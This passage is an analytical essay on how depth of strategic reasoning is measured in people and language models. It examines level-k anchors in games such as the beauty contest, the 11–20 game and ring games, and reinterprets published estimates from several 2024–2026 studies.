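Some games used to measure depth fail this condition almost at once. Zhang and Sarkar's example simplifies the negotiation game from *K-Level Reasoning*. Two players claim items from a shared pool, and each gets what they claimed if the claims are compatible. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the pool holds three books and two hats, and both players value every item. If level 0 claims two books and one hat, level 1 claims the remaining book and hat. Level 2 then claims two books and one hat, the same as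 level 0. This happens whatever level 0 claims, so the game can't distinguish two steps of reasoning from none.

Zhang and Sarkar designed the game Ring 11–20 to meet the condition. Five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and 3 extra points for choosing exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. A level-*k* player expects both neighbours to be at level *k* − 1.

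Their rule sets level-0 at 20. Level 1 undercuts that by 3 and chooses 17, level 2 chooses 14 and level 3 chooses 11. Level 4 breaks the pattern and chooses 18, because against neighbours who choose 11, 18 yields 18 + 3 = 21, while undercutting again yields 8 + 10 = 18 and choosing 20 yields 20. The sequence goes through ten different numbers before returning to 20 at level 10.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
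|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 20 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| Starting from 11 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 20 | 17 | 14 |

The second row shows that distinct levels don't remove the dependence on the anchor. If level-0 chose 11, a choice of 17 would move from level 1 to level 8, and a choice of 18 would move from level 4 to level 1. Changing the anchor in this game can therefore reverse who reasoned further, which never happens in the beauty contest when everybody shares the same anchor.

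A uniform anchor also changes the levels. Against neighbours who choose at random, 20 earns the most, so it becomes the level-1 choice and 17 becomes level 2. The original 11–20 game gave the same levels under both kinds of anchor, but the modified version does not. Against a random opponent, 68 earns 69.5 on average and 70 earns 70, so a choice of 68 is at level 2 with a uniform anchor and level 1 with an anchor of 70.

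### Following a stated ladder

Zhang and Sarkar tested their four models against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct answers ran from level 1 to level 10. Each model played each game 20 times at every depth in every condition.

In one condition, the prompt described the opponent in words. For the 11–20 game, it said that the level-0 opponent had no strategic awareness and simply tried to maximise their own base payoff. The model had to infer that this meant 70. The prompt described levels 1 to 3 by what each expects of the level below. From level 4 onwards, it gave the level's number, repeated the level-0 description, and explained that each level best-responds to the one below.

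In the other condition, the prompt didn't describe the opponent, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. A computer generated those choices with quantal response, so they included some mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers first with a described opponent, then with past choices at the lowest of three noise settings. The Ring 11–20 figures exclude the deepest target, because the correct answer there is 20 again.

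| Player | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |
| Calculated: best average payoff | – / 80 | – / 10 | – / 0 | – / 44 |

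When the prompt described the opponent, three of the models usually reached the right depth, even at levels far beyond what people typically reach. Sonnet was within one level of the target in at least 91 percent of trials in every game, but from the fifth target onwards it usually stopped one step short, although it worked out each best response correctly. The prompt's wording also changes at the fifth target, so Zhang and Sarkar can't tell whether the wording or the extra depth caused the shortfall.

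In the other three games, a model could work out the first step and repeat it without reasoning about what a player at each level believes. In Ring 11–20, a model that kept subtracting 3 would answer 8 at level 4, where the correct answer is 18. Qwen and DeepSeek scored about 86 percent there, so they weren't just repeating the first step.

### When the correct answer pays less

Accuracy fell sharply in two games when the models saw past choices. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's level from play than at following a description. But they scored the answers as if the opponent never made mistakes, and a player who allows for mistakes should often choose differently.

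The clearest case is the deepest target in the modified 11–20 game, where the opponent usually chose 52 and the correct answer was 50. The models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, although their written reasoning identified the opponent's usual choice almost exactly. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 default. Yet their noise formula implies that this opponent chooses 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so 50 earns 68.3 on average while 70 earns 70 for certain. At the second-deepest target, the correct answer of 52 earns 72.1 on average, and the models' choices closely tracked the correct level.

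The last row of the table extends this calculation to all four games, giving the score of a player who knows the exact probabilities behind the past choices and always picks the number with the highest average payoff. In the auction, this player would bid one more than the answer that counts as correct at eight of the ten targets, because a slightly higher bid also beats an opponent who overbids by one. She would be exactly right 10 percent of the time and within one level 90 percent of the time. The models were within one level in 78 to 90 percent of trials. In the Nash demand game, she would never give the answer that counts as correct.

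At the first target, the past choices came from a level-0 opponent that played at random, but the answer scored as correct was still based on the choice given by the rule. In the auction, the best bid against random bids is 10, but only 1 was scored as correct. The low scores with past choices are therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning.

The high scores with described opponents are better evidence, but they measure only the ability to follow a given ladder. Every trial supplied either a description of the opponent or a way to look up past choices, so the experiment doesn't show what a model assumes about unthinking players when it isn't told. A model could count ten steps down from 70 and still expect opponents in an ordinary game to choose at random. The result does help rule out one explanation of shallow play. If a model can follow ten stated steps but names 33 in a beauty contest,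 an inability to calculate the next step probably isn't why it stopped there.

### Two multipliers

With the beauty contest, an experimenter can estimate a model's anchor and depth together by having it play with two different multipliers. Call the multipliers *p* and *q*, and the guesses *x* and *y*. If the model starts from the same anchor *a* and takes the same number of steps *k* both times, then $x = ap^k$ and $y = aq^k$. Dividing one by the other removes the anchor, which gives

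$$k = \frac{\ln(x/y)}{\ln(p/q)}, \qquad a = \frac{x}{p^k}$$

Guesses of 22.2 with a multiplier of 2/3 and 12.5 with a multiplier of 1/2 imply *k* = 2 steps from a starting point of *a* = 50. The first guess alone could also be one step from 33.3, but a player who took one step from 33.3 would guess 16.7 when the multiplier is 1/2.

The method fails if the anchor changes with the multiplier, as it would if the fraction in the rules shifted the model's starting point towards that fraction. Suppose a model takes two steps in both games but starts from 55 when the multiplier is 2/3 and from 50 when it is 1/2. Its guesses are then 24.4 and 12.5, and the formula gives 2.3 steps from an anchor of 63, higher than either true anchor. Using multipliers that are further apart reduces the error. With 2/3 and 1/3, the same 10 percent difference between the anchors adds only 0.14 steps to the estimated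 depth.

The formula also fails if the model's depth changes with the multiplier. A model that starts from 50 and takes two steps with a multiplier of 2/3 but one with 1/2 would name 22.2 and 25, and the formula would give −0.4 steps. If it instead takes one step with 2/3 and two with 1/2, the formula gives 3.4 steps from a starting point of 133, which is off the scale. These results are clearly wrong, but a smaller change in depth could give a plausible wrong answer. A third multiplier can be used to check the result, since a model that takes two steps from 50 should name 28.1 when the multiplier is 3/4.

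An experimenter testing a language model should allow decimal guesses, because rounding the original guesses to 22 and 13 changes the estimate to 1.8 steps from a starting point of 46. The experimenter should also avoid the multiplier 2/3, which most published experiments use. A model might recall its answer to the 2/3 game but calculate its answer to the other, and the formula would then combine two unrelated numbers.

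### Orders of rationality

Some researchers avoid assuming an anchor by measuring players' orders of rationality instead of their levels. A player is first-order rational if she best-responds to some belief about the others. She is second-order rational if she also believes that the others are rational, third-order rational if she also believes that they believe this, and so on. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020), in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*, prove that adding an anchor to these beliefs needn't narrow the choices consistent with each order, even though the anchor determines what players at each level do.

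The usual games reveal almost nothing about these orders. In the original 11–20 game, every amount is a best response to some other amount, including 20, which is the best response to 11. Any request is therefore consistent with every order of rationality. Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that we can't infer the distribution of orders from the distribution of levels in the 11–20 game or the beauty contest. More generally, a single choice can at best set a maximum on a player's order of rationality.

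*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) introduces a set of games that reveal more. Four players each choose one of three actions. For Players 1, 2 and 3, the payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. Player 4's payoff depends on their own action and Player 1's, but one action is best for Player 4 whatever Player 1 does. The game has two versions that differ only in Player 4's payoffs, so that Player 4's best action is *a* in the first and *c* in the second.

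Each of 116 people played all four positions in both versions. The *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* lists their choices. The table shows a typical pattern for each order, with the first version's choice listed before the second's.

| Order | As Player 1 | As Player 2 | As Player 3 | As Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, a | b, b | a, a | a, c |
| 2 | a, a | b, b | a, b | a, c |
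| 3 | a, a | b, a | a, b | a, c |
| 4 | a, c | b, a | a, b | a, c |

A first-order player changes her action only as Player 4, where her own payoffs change. A second-order player also changes as Player 3, because she expects Player 4 to behave rationally. A third-order player also changes as Player 2, and a fourth-order player changes in every position.

The key assumption is that a player whose reasoning doesn't reach Player 4's payoffs makes the same choice in both versions. She may think that unthinking players choose at random or prefer the first option, as long as she believes the same thing both times. Kneeland found that 93 percent of people were at least first-order rational, 71 percent at least second-order, 44 percent at least third-order and 22 percent at least fourth-order. Of the 116 people, 79 matched one of the predicted patterns exactly, and Kneeland assigned another 30 to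 an order by allowing for errors.

The anchor still matters for converting orders into levels. Suppose level-0 players look only at their own payoffs and choose the action with the highest average. As Player 4 they would switch from *a* to *c*, because an action that is always best also has the highest average. They would look first-order rational, and a level-1 player who anticipated the switch would look second-order rational. If level-0 players chose uniformly at random, a level-1 player would look only first-order rational. The order therefore equals the level under the uniform anchor and is one higher under the highest-average anchor. This ambiguity is much smaller than in the beauty contest.

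But the experimenter learns nothing about where players start, and a ring of four players can't reveal any order of rationality above the fourth. The results also may not carry over to other games. In *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn that the choice of game can affect the order a researcher identifies. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) report that Cerigioni's group found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's depth of reasoning in ring games and in beauty contests.

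Chen and colleagues suspected that people's beliefs about their opponents caused much of this instability. Somebody who can reason four steps may use only two if she expects others to stop at one, so her choices give only a lower bound on her ability. They had people play ring games and two-player guessing games against computers, and told them that the computers were fully rational. About 38 percent of people showed the same order in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than if their orders in the two games were unrelated. When the same people played against choices that other people had made, their orders matched no more often than chance would predict. They also reasoned further against the computers.

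An experimenter can give a language model the same information in a sentence. This fixes the opponent at the highest level of reasoning, whereas Zhang and Sarkar's descriptions fix level 0. A model that recognises the game might then give its equilibrium from memory, so unfamiliar payoffs are especially important here.

### The large game

Another design tests whether a player reasons in levels at all. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2021), people play what the draft calls the large game. The table gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

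| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| b | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| c | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| d | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

With a uniform level-0, a level-1 row player chooses *a* and a level-1 column player chooses C. The best response to C is *a*, to *a* is B, to B is *b*, and to *b* is C. Every player above level 0 therefore chooses *a* or *b* as the row player and B or C as the column player. A row player who expects only B or C can earn at least 12 from *a*, and 14 from *b* if she is sure of B, so the game is worth more than 12 to her whatever her level.

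In the second game, the column player has an action that is always best, and a row player who expects it earns exactly 12. Someone who reasons in levels and thinks the opponent is rational should therefore prefer the large game. A player who thinks the opponent is rational but can't predict them further might not, because if all four columns seem equally likely, the large game's best action earns only 9 on average.

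In a later version, Halevy and colleagues renamed it the iterative-reasoning game and replaced the uniform level-0 with a non-strategic player. This player may use any reasonable rule based only on their own payoffs, such as choosing the action with the highest average payoff or the highest possible payoff. The prediction stays the same whichever of these rules the player uses, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them.

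They had 235 students in Toronto choose actions in both games and then choose between playing each game and taking various sure amounts of money. About half of the choices were inconsistent with reasoning in levels. Among people who seemed to believe their opponent was rational, the figure was 64 percent. An analyst using an ordinary game could still have assigned many of these people a level.

The test can't measure how many levels a model reasons through, since the prediction is the same for every level from 2 upwards. An experimenter could ask a language model to choose between the two games, but its preference would mean little unless it also chose the 12-point action in the second game. Otherwise, it might prefer the large game without thinking about the opponent.

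## Published estimates for language models under other anchors

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) gives the most detailed estimates for language models. It covers three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering (o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). All six date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer models have replaced them.

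Each model played the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and a two-player guessing game 100 times each. In the guessing game, each player has their own range and multiplier, and earns more the closer their guess is to their multiplier times the other player's guess. Level-0 means something different in the 11–20 game than in the other two.

| Game | Level-0 choice | How the fit treats answers that match no level |
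|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest | Uniform from 0 to 100, so 50 on average | As level 0 |
| Guessing game | Uniform over the player's range, so the midpoint on average | As level 0 |
| 11–20 game | Exactly 20 | As a separate random type |

The next table gives the estimates of tau, the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. The first three columns cover beauty contests with 11 players, and the fourth covers a two-player contest with a multiplier of 2/3. The estimates for people come from other researchers' published data.

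| | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/3 | Two players | Guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
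| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee conclude that in the standard beauty contest the reasoning models were on average at least one or two levels ahead of the standard ones. The tau estimates mostly fit this conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model. A wrong anchor probably doesn't explain the lead, because the reasoning models would have to start from somewhere between 33 and 22 while the standard models started from 50.

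The exact order of the taus is less certain because Kader and Lee fitted tau to the whole distribution of answers. Changing a shared anchor never changes the ranking when tau is fitted to an average, but in a fit to the whole distribution, a new anchor moves the predicted choices away from the numbers where answers bunch. With an anchor of 42, for example, a level-1 player names 28, so answers of 33 match no prediction, and the fit must either allow more noise or count them as level 0. Kader and Lee have published their data, so anyone can refit the model with another anchor.

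### A human estimate of zero

The table's strangest estimate is the tau of 0.00 for people in the standard beauty contest. It comes from 67 of Nagel's subjects and, taken literally, means they all chose at random. Camerer and colleagues found a median tau of 1.61 for beauty contests and suggested 1.5 for other games. Matching only the average choice of Nagel's subjects, 36.7, gives a tau of about 1.1.

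The estimator is probably at fault. Level 0 has to account for every answer that isn't close to a predicted choice, and a single parameter, tau, sets the share of every level. If human choices are scattered enough, the best-fitting tau can be zero even when many people reasoned one or two steps.

The confidence intervals also suggest that the estimates are unstable. The interval for people runs from 0.00 to 1.09, and the one for Claude Sonnet 4 runs from 0.00 to 4.23. Kader and Lee obtained these intervals by repeatedly resampling the answers, so for Claude Sonnet 4, some resamples of the same 100 answers must have given a tau near 0 and others a tau near 4. When the prompt didn't specify the number of players, the estimate for people was 3.01, although the anchor and the multiplier were the same. By contrast, the interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from 2.87 to 2.87, probably because the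 model gave nearly the same answer every time. Such an interval doesn't include any uncertainty about where the model started.

So the table doesn't show that o1-preview reasoned more than four steps further than people. Kader and Lee also compared the raw answers, which doesn't depend on the choice of level-0. GPT-4 and all three reasoning models tended to choose lower numbers than Nagel's subjects.

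### Multipliers above 1 and contests for two

With a multiplier of 4/3, five of the six models have a tau of 0.00. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions of the game in which each step lowers the number, and adapted badly to one in which each step raises it.

Tau ranks o1-preview ahead of people (0.95 against 0.36) and Claude Sonnet 4 behind them (0.00), but the raw answers give a different ranking. Deeper reasoning leads to higher numbers in this game, and o1-preview's answers were lower than people's overall, while Claude Sonnet 4's were somewhat higher. The estimates of zero also depend on starting from 50. A model that takes one step from 42 answers 56, which is only 0.4 steps from 50, so the fit could easily count it as level 0.

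A model might also have started from a number in the prompt. Kader and Lee explained the rules with two worked examples, and in the 11-player games with an average as the target, the averages in those examples were 20 and 50. With a multiplier of 2/3, a model that took one step from 20 would name 13.3, which is 3.3 steps from 50. With a multiplier of 4/3, it would name 26.7, which no positive level starting from 50 can explain. One step from 20 would therefore look like deep reasoning in the first game and noise in the second. The estimates don't show whether any model did this, but an experimenter could find out by changing the numbers in the examples.

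The estimate of 7.09 for o1-preview in the two-player contest is also misleading. A tau that high puts about 84 percent of players above step 4, and Kader and Lee's model treats all of those players as an equilibrium type that names 0. But they assume that level-0 players choose uniformly at random, and 0 is the only best response to a single such opponent, so naming 0 takes only one step. Their model doesn't account for this because it multiplies the expected average by 2/3 at every step, regardless of the number of players.

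### Comparing levels across games

People appear to take no steps in the standard beauty contest, 1.8 in the guessing game and 3.1 in the 11–20 game. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same games are 4.0, 1.9 and 0.0. If we took these numbers at face value, Claude would reason much further than people in the beauty contest and much less far in the 11–20 game.

In the guessing game, the guess predicted for each level depends on the midpoint. In one of the 16 versions, a player with a multiplier of 0.5 can guess from 100 to 900, and the opponent, with a multiplier of 1.5, can guess from 100 to 500.

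| Level-0 choice | Level of a guess of 250 | Level of a guess of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of own range | 2 | 5 |
| Upper limit | 1 | 9 |
| Lower limit | none | 0 |

Each of these levels is calculated as the lowest that fits. A guess of 100 is also the equilibrium choice, so this player is at equilibrium without taking any steps if level-0 players name their lower limit. Counting equilibrium choices avoids this problem. By this measure, o1-preview chose the equilibrium more often than people did in 12 of the 16 versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 10. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are missing because they got nearly all the practice questions about best responses wrong.

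In the 11–20 game, Claude Sonnet 4's tau of zero depends on how the analyst treats low requests. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash asked for lower amounts than people did. Kader and Lee allow levels only up to 4, a request for 16, and treat requests for 15 or less as random. Without that limit, a request for 15 would count as level 5, so the same answers could be interpreted as showing no reasoning or a great deal of it.

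The limit is sensible for people, since Arad and Rubinstein's subjects who made low requests often said they were guessing. It is harder to defend for a reasoning model, because a model that worked out the equilibrium and followed it would ask for 15 a quarter of the time, and the fit would count those requests as random. Reading the model's reasoning would help settle whether its low requests were guesses.

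Kader and Lee also miscalculate best responses in this game. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a player takes the average request they expect, rounds it to a whole number and subtracts 1. But the bonus depends on the other player's exact request, so the player should consider how likely each request is instead of the average. Under their rule, a step-3 player asks for 17 only when tau is at least 3.65, but 17 is the best response once tau exceeds about 2.26.

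Rounding also makes the predictions jump at taus of 1.00, 2.45 and 3.65. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's estimate is exactly 1.00, and the interval for people ends at 3.65. In the costless version, the estimate for people is 2.45. These figures probably reflect the rounding more than anyone's reasoning. When Kader and Lee fitted the level-k model instead, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned at least about as deeply as people.

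The human benchmark may also be too high. Some models misunderstood what to do against an opponent who asks for 11, so Kader and Lee added a sentence saying that a request for 20 earns 20 in that case. They acknowledge that this makes the instructions much like those of Arad and Rubinstein's cycle version, which draws attention to 20. But they compared the models with people who had played the basic version, and Arad and Rubinstein's subjects took more steps from 20 in that version than in the cycle version.

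### Rescoring average guesses

Some studies report average guesses, which are easy to rescore. Lu (2024), in *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests*, analysed 150 one-shot contests with a multiplier of 2/3 among models from 2023 or earlier. The highest allowed number in each contest was drawn at random from 0 to 1,000, and Lu rescaled the guesses to a 0–100 scale. The levels below are calculated from the reported averages, with each average treated as a single guess.

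| | Average | From 42 | From 50 | From 57.6 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.9 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 2.19 |
| Claude 2 | 41.6 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 2.16 |
| Claude 1 | 47.7 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 1.83 |
| PaLM | 50.0 | −0.43 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 1.71 |
| Baichuan2 | 51.2 | −0.49 | −0.06 | 0.29 | 1.65 |
| ChatGLM3 | 52.0 | −0.53 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
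| Llama 2 | 59.5 | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| Nagel's subjects | 36.7 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 2.47 |

Lu counted the models' average levels from two of these anchors. They were between 0 and 1 from the midpoint, and between 1 and 2.5 from the upper limit. Lu thought the upper limit might well be the natural starting point, because it appears in the prompt, while a model has to calculate the midpoint. Lu still used the midpoint for the rest of the analysis. The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, gives only the range from 0 to 1.

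The level calculated from a model's average answer can differ from the average level of its individual answers. Suppose a model names 20 half the time and 84 the other half. Its average answer is 52, which is at level −0.1 from an anchor of 50, but its two answers are at levels 2.3 and −1.3, which average 0.5. This may be why Lu lists ChatGLM3 among the models with high strategic levels even though its average answer is above 50. Rescoring the average level properly would require every answer.

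Within the table, the ranking is the same under every shared anchor. GPT-3.5 ranks slightly ahead of GPT-4, which surprised Lu. Lu suggested that GPT-4 might be less capable at this task or might have learned noisier strategies from more training data. Different starting points could also explain the ranking. GPT-3.5's most common answer was about 33, which is one step from 50, and GPT-4's was about 44, which is two steps from 100. If the models did start from 50 and 100, GPT-4 reasoned one step further than GPT-3.5 even though its answer was higher.

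Lu also concludes that the models reasoned less deeply than people. The gap is small for the better models. If we count from 50 for both GPT-4 and Nagel's subjects, GPT-4 is 0.28 levels behind, and the gap disappears if GPT-4 started from 56. If we counted the models from 100 and people from 50, which could easily happen when comparing figures from different papers, every model in the table would be ahead of people.

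Lu's least secure result is the "level-0" label. Lu applies it to ChatGLM3, Baichuan2, Claude 1 and PaLM because their answers were concentrated near the midpoint. But an answer of 50 is one step from an anchor of 75 and 1.7 steps from an anchor of 100. It counts as level-0 only if the anchor is already assumed to be 50, so these answers can't confirm that anchor. Lu gives Llama 2 the same label because its answers were widely scattered. These two patterns are quite different, and at most one of them can match any particular level-0 distribution.

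### Two players again

*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) tests four models from 2024 in two-player beauty contests with a multiplier of 2/3. It compares the models with 132 students and 130 professionals from an earlier experiment, and counts reasoning steps from 50 for both the models and the people.

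Their formal payoff rewards a player for being close to two thirds of the average of both numbers. With only two players, a player's own number has a large effect on that average. If the other player names 50, naming 25 hits the target exactly, because the average is then 37.5. Each step should therefore halve the number. The last column of the table uses this correction, and all the levels are calculated.

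| | Average | From 42 | From 50 | From 57.6 | From 100 | From 50, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 0.49 |
| Professionals | 27.7 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 1.80 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 0.85 | 1.28 | 1.63 | 2.99 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.50 | 1.93 | 2.27 | 3.64 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.49 | 2.92 | 3.27 | 4.63 | 1.71 |
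| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.26 | 3.69 | 4.04 | 5.40 | 2.16 |

The correction lowers GPT-4o's estimate by more than 1.5 levels, a bigger change than moving its anchor from 50 to 42 or 57.6. The correction doesn't change the ranking.

A different anchor could overturn some comparisons with the students more easily than others. Claude 3.5 Haiku's lead disappears if it started from 42 while the students started from 50, and 42 is a common default among the smaller models measured. GPT-4o would have to start from about 16 to lose its lead, which seems unlikely, so it is fairly safe to say that it reasoned more deeply than the students, if the models were counting down from a starting number at all. None of the models chose 0, which can't lose to any other number, whereas about 10 percent of the students and 36 percent of the professionals did.

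Trencsenyi and colleagues also had the models count the nested beliefs in their own written reasoning. The counts averaged 2.17 for both Claude models, 2.27 for GPT-4o and 2.57 for GPT-4o mini, a much narrower range than the levels calculated from the guesses. If these counts were the true numbers of steps, and each step multiplied the previous number by two thirds, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have started from about 72 and GPT-4o from about 28. These starting points are unreliable because the counts may include the player's own perspective and the models were judging themselves. Still, the models might differ more in where they start than in how many steps they take.

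### Learning over several rounds

Kader and Lee also had groups of 11 copies of a model play ten rounds and told them the average after each one. The chosen numbers fell towards 0 when the multiplier was 2/3, and Kader and Lee concluded that feedback lets models reach higher orders of strategic reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved least, ending at about level 3.

That conclusion depends on keeping the anchor at 50. A model that always takes one step from the previous round's average, starting from 50, names 33.3 in the first round and 0.9 in the tenth. It rises from level 1 to level 10 when counted from 50, though it never reasons more than one step in any round. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, falling from 50 to the level-3 choice of 14.8 over nine rounds of feedback would take an average of only a third of a step per round.

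Lu moved the anchor to the previous round's average, as Nagel had done with people. In Lu's six-round games, average levels stayed between 0 and 1.4. The levels still rose for most models, so the strength of their responses changed somewhat, but far less than a fixed anchor would suggest.

### The same model on another day

Gao and colleagues found a two-level gap between most models and people in the 11–20 game. For the models that asked for 19, the gap is the same whether level 0 asks for 20 or chooses at random, because 19 is level 1 and 17 is level 3 in both cases.

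The anchor matters for a model that asks for 20. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 19.99 in April 2024, so it almost always asked for 20. That is level-0 play if the anchor is 20. With a uniform anchor, a level-0 player asks for 20 only one time in ten, and no level below 10 always asks for it.

When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 19.03, almost one level deeper than before. The prompt's language had a similar effect on GPT-4, whose answer was always 19 in English but almost always 20 in Chinese. Differences of one level between models, or between a model and people, could therefore come from the date or language of the experiment as well as from the anchor.

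### Models from 2026

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 38 games. The models' strategic depth scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.11. Affonso takes this as evidence that models from different developers have converged on similar strategic competence.

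A coefficient of variation is meaningful only if the score has a natural zero, and levels don't have one. Moving the anchor adds the same amount to every level, which changes the mean but not the standard deviation. For the four models that Trencsenyi and colleagues tested, the coefficient is about 0.38 when levels are counted from 50 and about 0.22 when they are counted from 100. Converting Affonso's scores into levels would require the individual guesses, which are in a public dataset. The first-round guesses would be the most useful because later prompts in repeated games include the results of earlier rounds.

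Zhang and Sarkar (2026) measured whether models could follow a stated opponent, so their results are no substitute for measuring where models start on their own.

### Remembering a famous game

A model might also give a low number because it remembers the beauty contest. In that case no anchor is right, and rescoring only relabels a remembered answer. Teo proposes a version of this explanation in which models retrieve a level when they recognise the type of game.

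Kader and Lee's results offer some support, since all six models had a higher tau with the famous multiplier of 2/3 than with 1/2. Starting from about 36 in both games could close this gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but the other five models would need to start from somewhere between 8 and 22, which is hard to believe. These starting points are rough because the calculation treats each tau as a level. Memory would explain the gap more easily, but so could the unstable estimator or the different winning numbers in the worked examples.

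GPT-4 also answered the practice questions about best responses correctly in the beauty contest, but almost never did so in the less familiar guessing game. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 relied on memory, because the guessing game also has much longer instructions and harder arithmetic.

Lu's random upper limits provide good evidence that GPT-3.5 wasn't just repeating a remembered number. If the limit is 600, a remembered answer of 33 becomes 5.5 when rescaled to 0–100. GPT-3.5's answers instead clustered around a third of the limit, which is 200 in this example, so it must have adjusted its answer to the range. It could still have remembered the procedure of taking two thirds of the midpoint. A step count would then describe the procedure correctly, but it wouldn't show that the model had thought about its opponents.

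A model may also remember what people chose and reason from there. In contests run by newspapers, readers' choices averaged about 23. Two thirds of that is 15.4, which is 2.9 steps from 50 but one step from the remembered average, so counting from 50 would credit the model with almost two extra steps. An answer of 15.4 would be excellent if the opponents resembled newspaper readers.

Gao and colleagues tested how access to published results affects a model's choices in the 11–20 game. Given only the rules, GPT-4 always chose 19. When it could look up Arad and Rubinstein's article, its average choice fell to 18.5, which adds half a level. They also trained GPT-4o on the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 subjects, along with reconstructed reasons for those choices. GPT-4o then averaged 17.4, or 2.6 levels below 20, and its choices were statistically indistinguishable from the subjects'.
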